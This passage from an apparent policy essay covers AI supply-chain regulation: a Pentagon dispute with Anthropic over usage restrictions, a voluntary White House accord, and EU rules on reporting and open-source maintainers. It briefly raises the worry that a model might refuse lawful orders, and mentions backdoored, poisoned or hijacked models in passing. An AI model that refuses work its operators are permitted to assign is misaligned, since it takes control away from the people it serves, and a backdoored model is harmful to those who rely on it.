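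The Pentagon's best argument concerns its dependence on suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know whether a model will refuse an order. Nobody can reliably determine this from the model's weights, and a developer could train a new version to refuse more.

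But all AI developers can shape their models, so this ability alone does not distinguish a dangerous supplier from a safe one. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, whereas a backdoor works only if the buyer doesn't know about it. If the Pentagon found a restriction unacceptable, it could have bought from another supplier. Using an exclusion power for a contract dispute also makes the designation less informative to other buyers, who cannot learn from it whether Claude is easier to poison or hijack than its rivals.

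The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the whole federal government, but it affects other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. If the furniture retailer sold desks to an army base and its assistant ran on Claude, its lawyers would have to decide whether answering the base's delivery questions was part of performing the contract. With a component list, they would at least know which model the assistant used.

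### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

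The accord may still have some effect. A company that falsely tells the public it has hired an independent auditor could face a claim under ordinary consumer law for deceiving customers. Outsiders can also check whether the signatories keep their later promise to hire auditors by 31 December. What the auditors examine matters more, because an audit of whether a board committee meets regularly would reveal little about poisoned data or stolen publishing credentials. The accord also does not bind the model hubs, package maintainers and small developers that the retailer depends on.

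### Voluntary and mandatory approaches

Voluntary guidance is faster to produce than law. The Australian agency published its supply chain advice in October 2025 and released a revised version with seven partners less than five months later. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the first high-risk systems will not have to comply with Article 15 until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. An agency can also correct bad advice quickly, whereas postponing the AI Act's duties took another law. Reporting rules go out of date more slowly than technical ones because a duty to report an exploited flaw also covers new kinds of attack.

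Mandatory rules reach companies that would otherwise do nothing, including suppliers whose customers bear most of the cost of a breach. Guidance tends to reach organisations that already have staff to read it. Purchasing rules are in between, because they bind only companies that want the contract. If a supplier improves its product for all customers to satisfy the Pentagon, a retailer that buys the same product benefits too.

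Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies. A €40,000 assessment would equal 2% of yearly revenue for a firm with sales of €2 million, but only 0.002% for one with sales of €2 billion. The Cyber Resilience Act eases this burden somewhat. Small firms do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and volunteers who develop open-source software non-commercially are generally exempt. Foundations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

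Maintainers may still end up with more work. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. The rule could bring volunteers useful fixes, but it could also lead 200 companies to ask the same volunteer for security documents, each to protect itself. A single public document that all of them could use would be less of a burden, particularly if the companies paid for it.

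None of the four joint documents requires organisations to report whether they followed the advice, so agencies can count downloads and signatories but can't tell how many systems became safer. The supplier attestations that the White House withdrew gave slightly better evidence, because a false statement could have legal consequences. However, a signed form does not show that a company's controls work. An independent test is more convincing, provided the supplier doesn't choose both the tester and what is tested.

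Europe's reporting platform could eventually supply some of the missing evidence. If ENISA published how many reports concerned AI products, how quickly manufacturers fixed the flaws and how often the same flaw returned, researchers could begin to compare companies that follow a standard with those that do not. Researchers would have to allow for how closely each company monitors its products.
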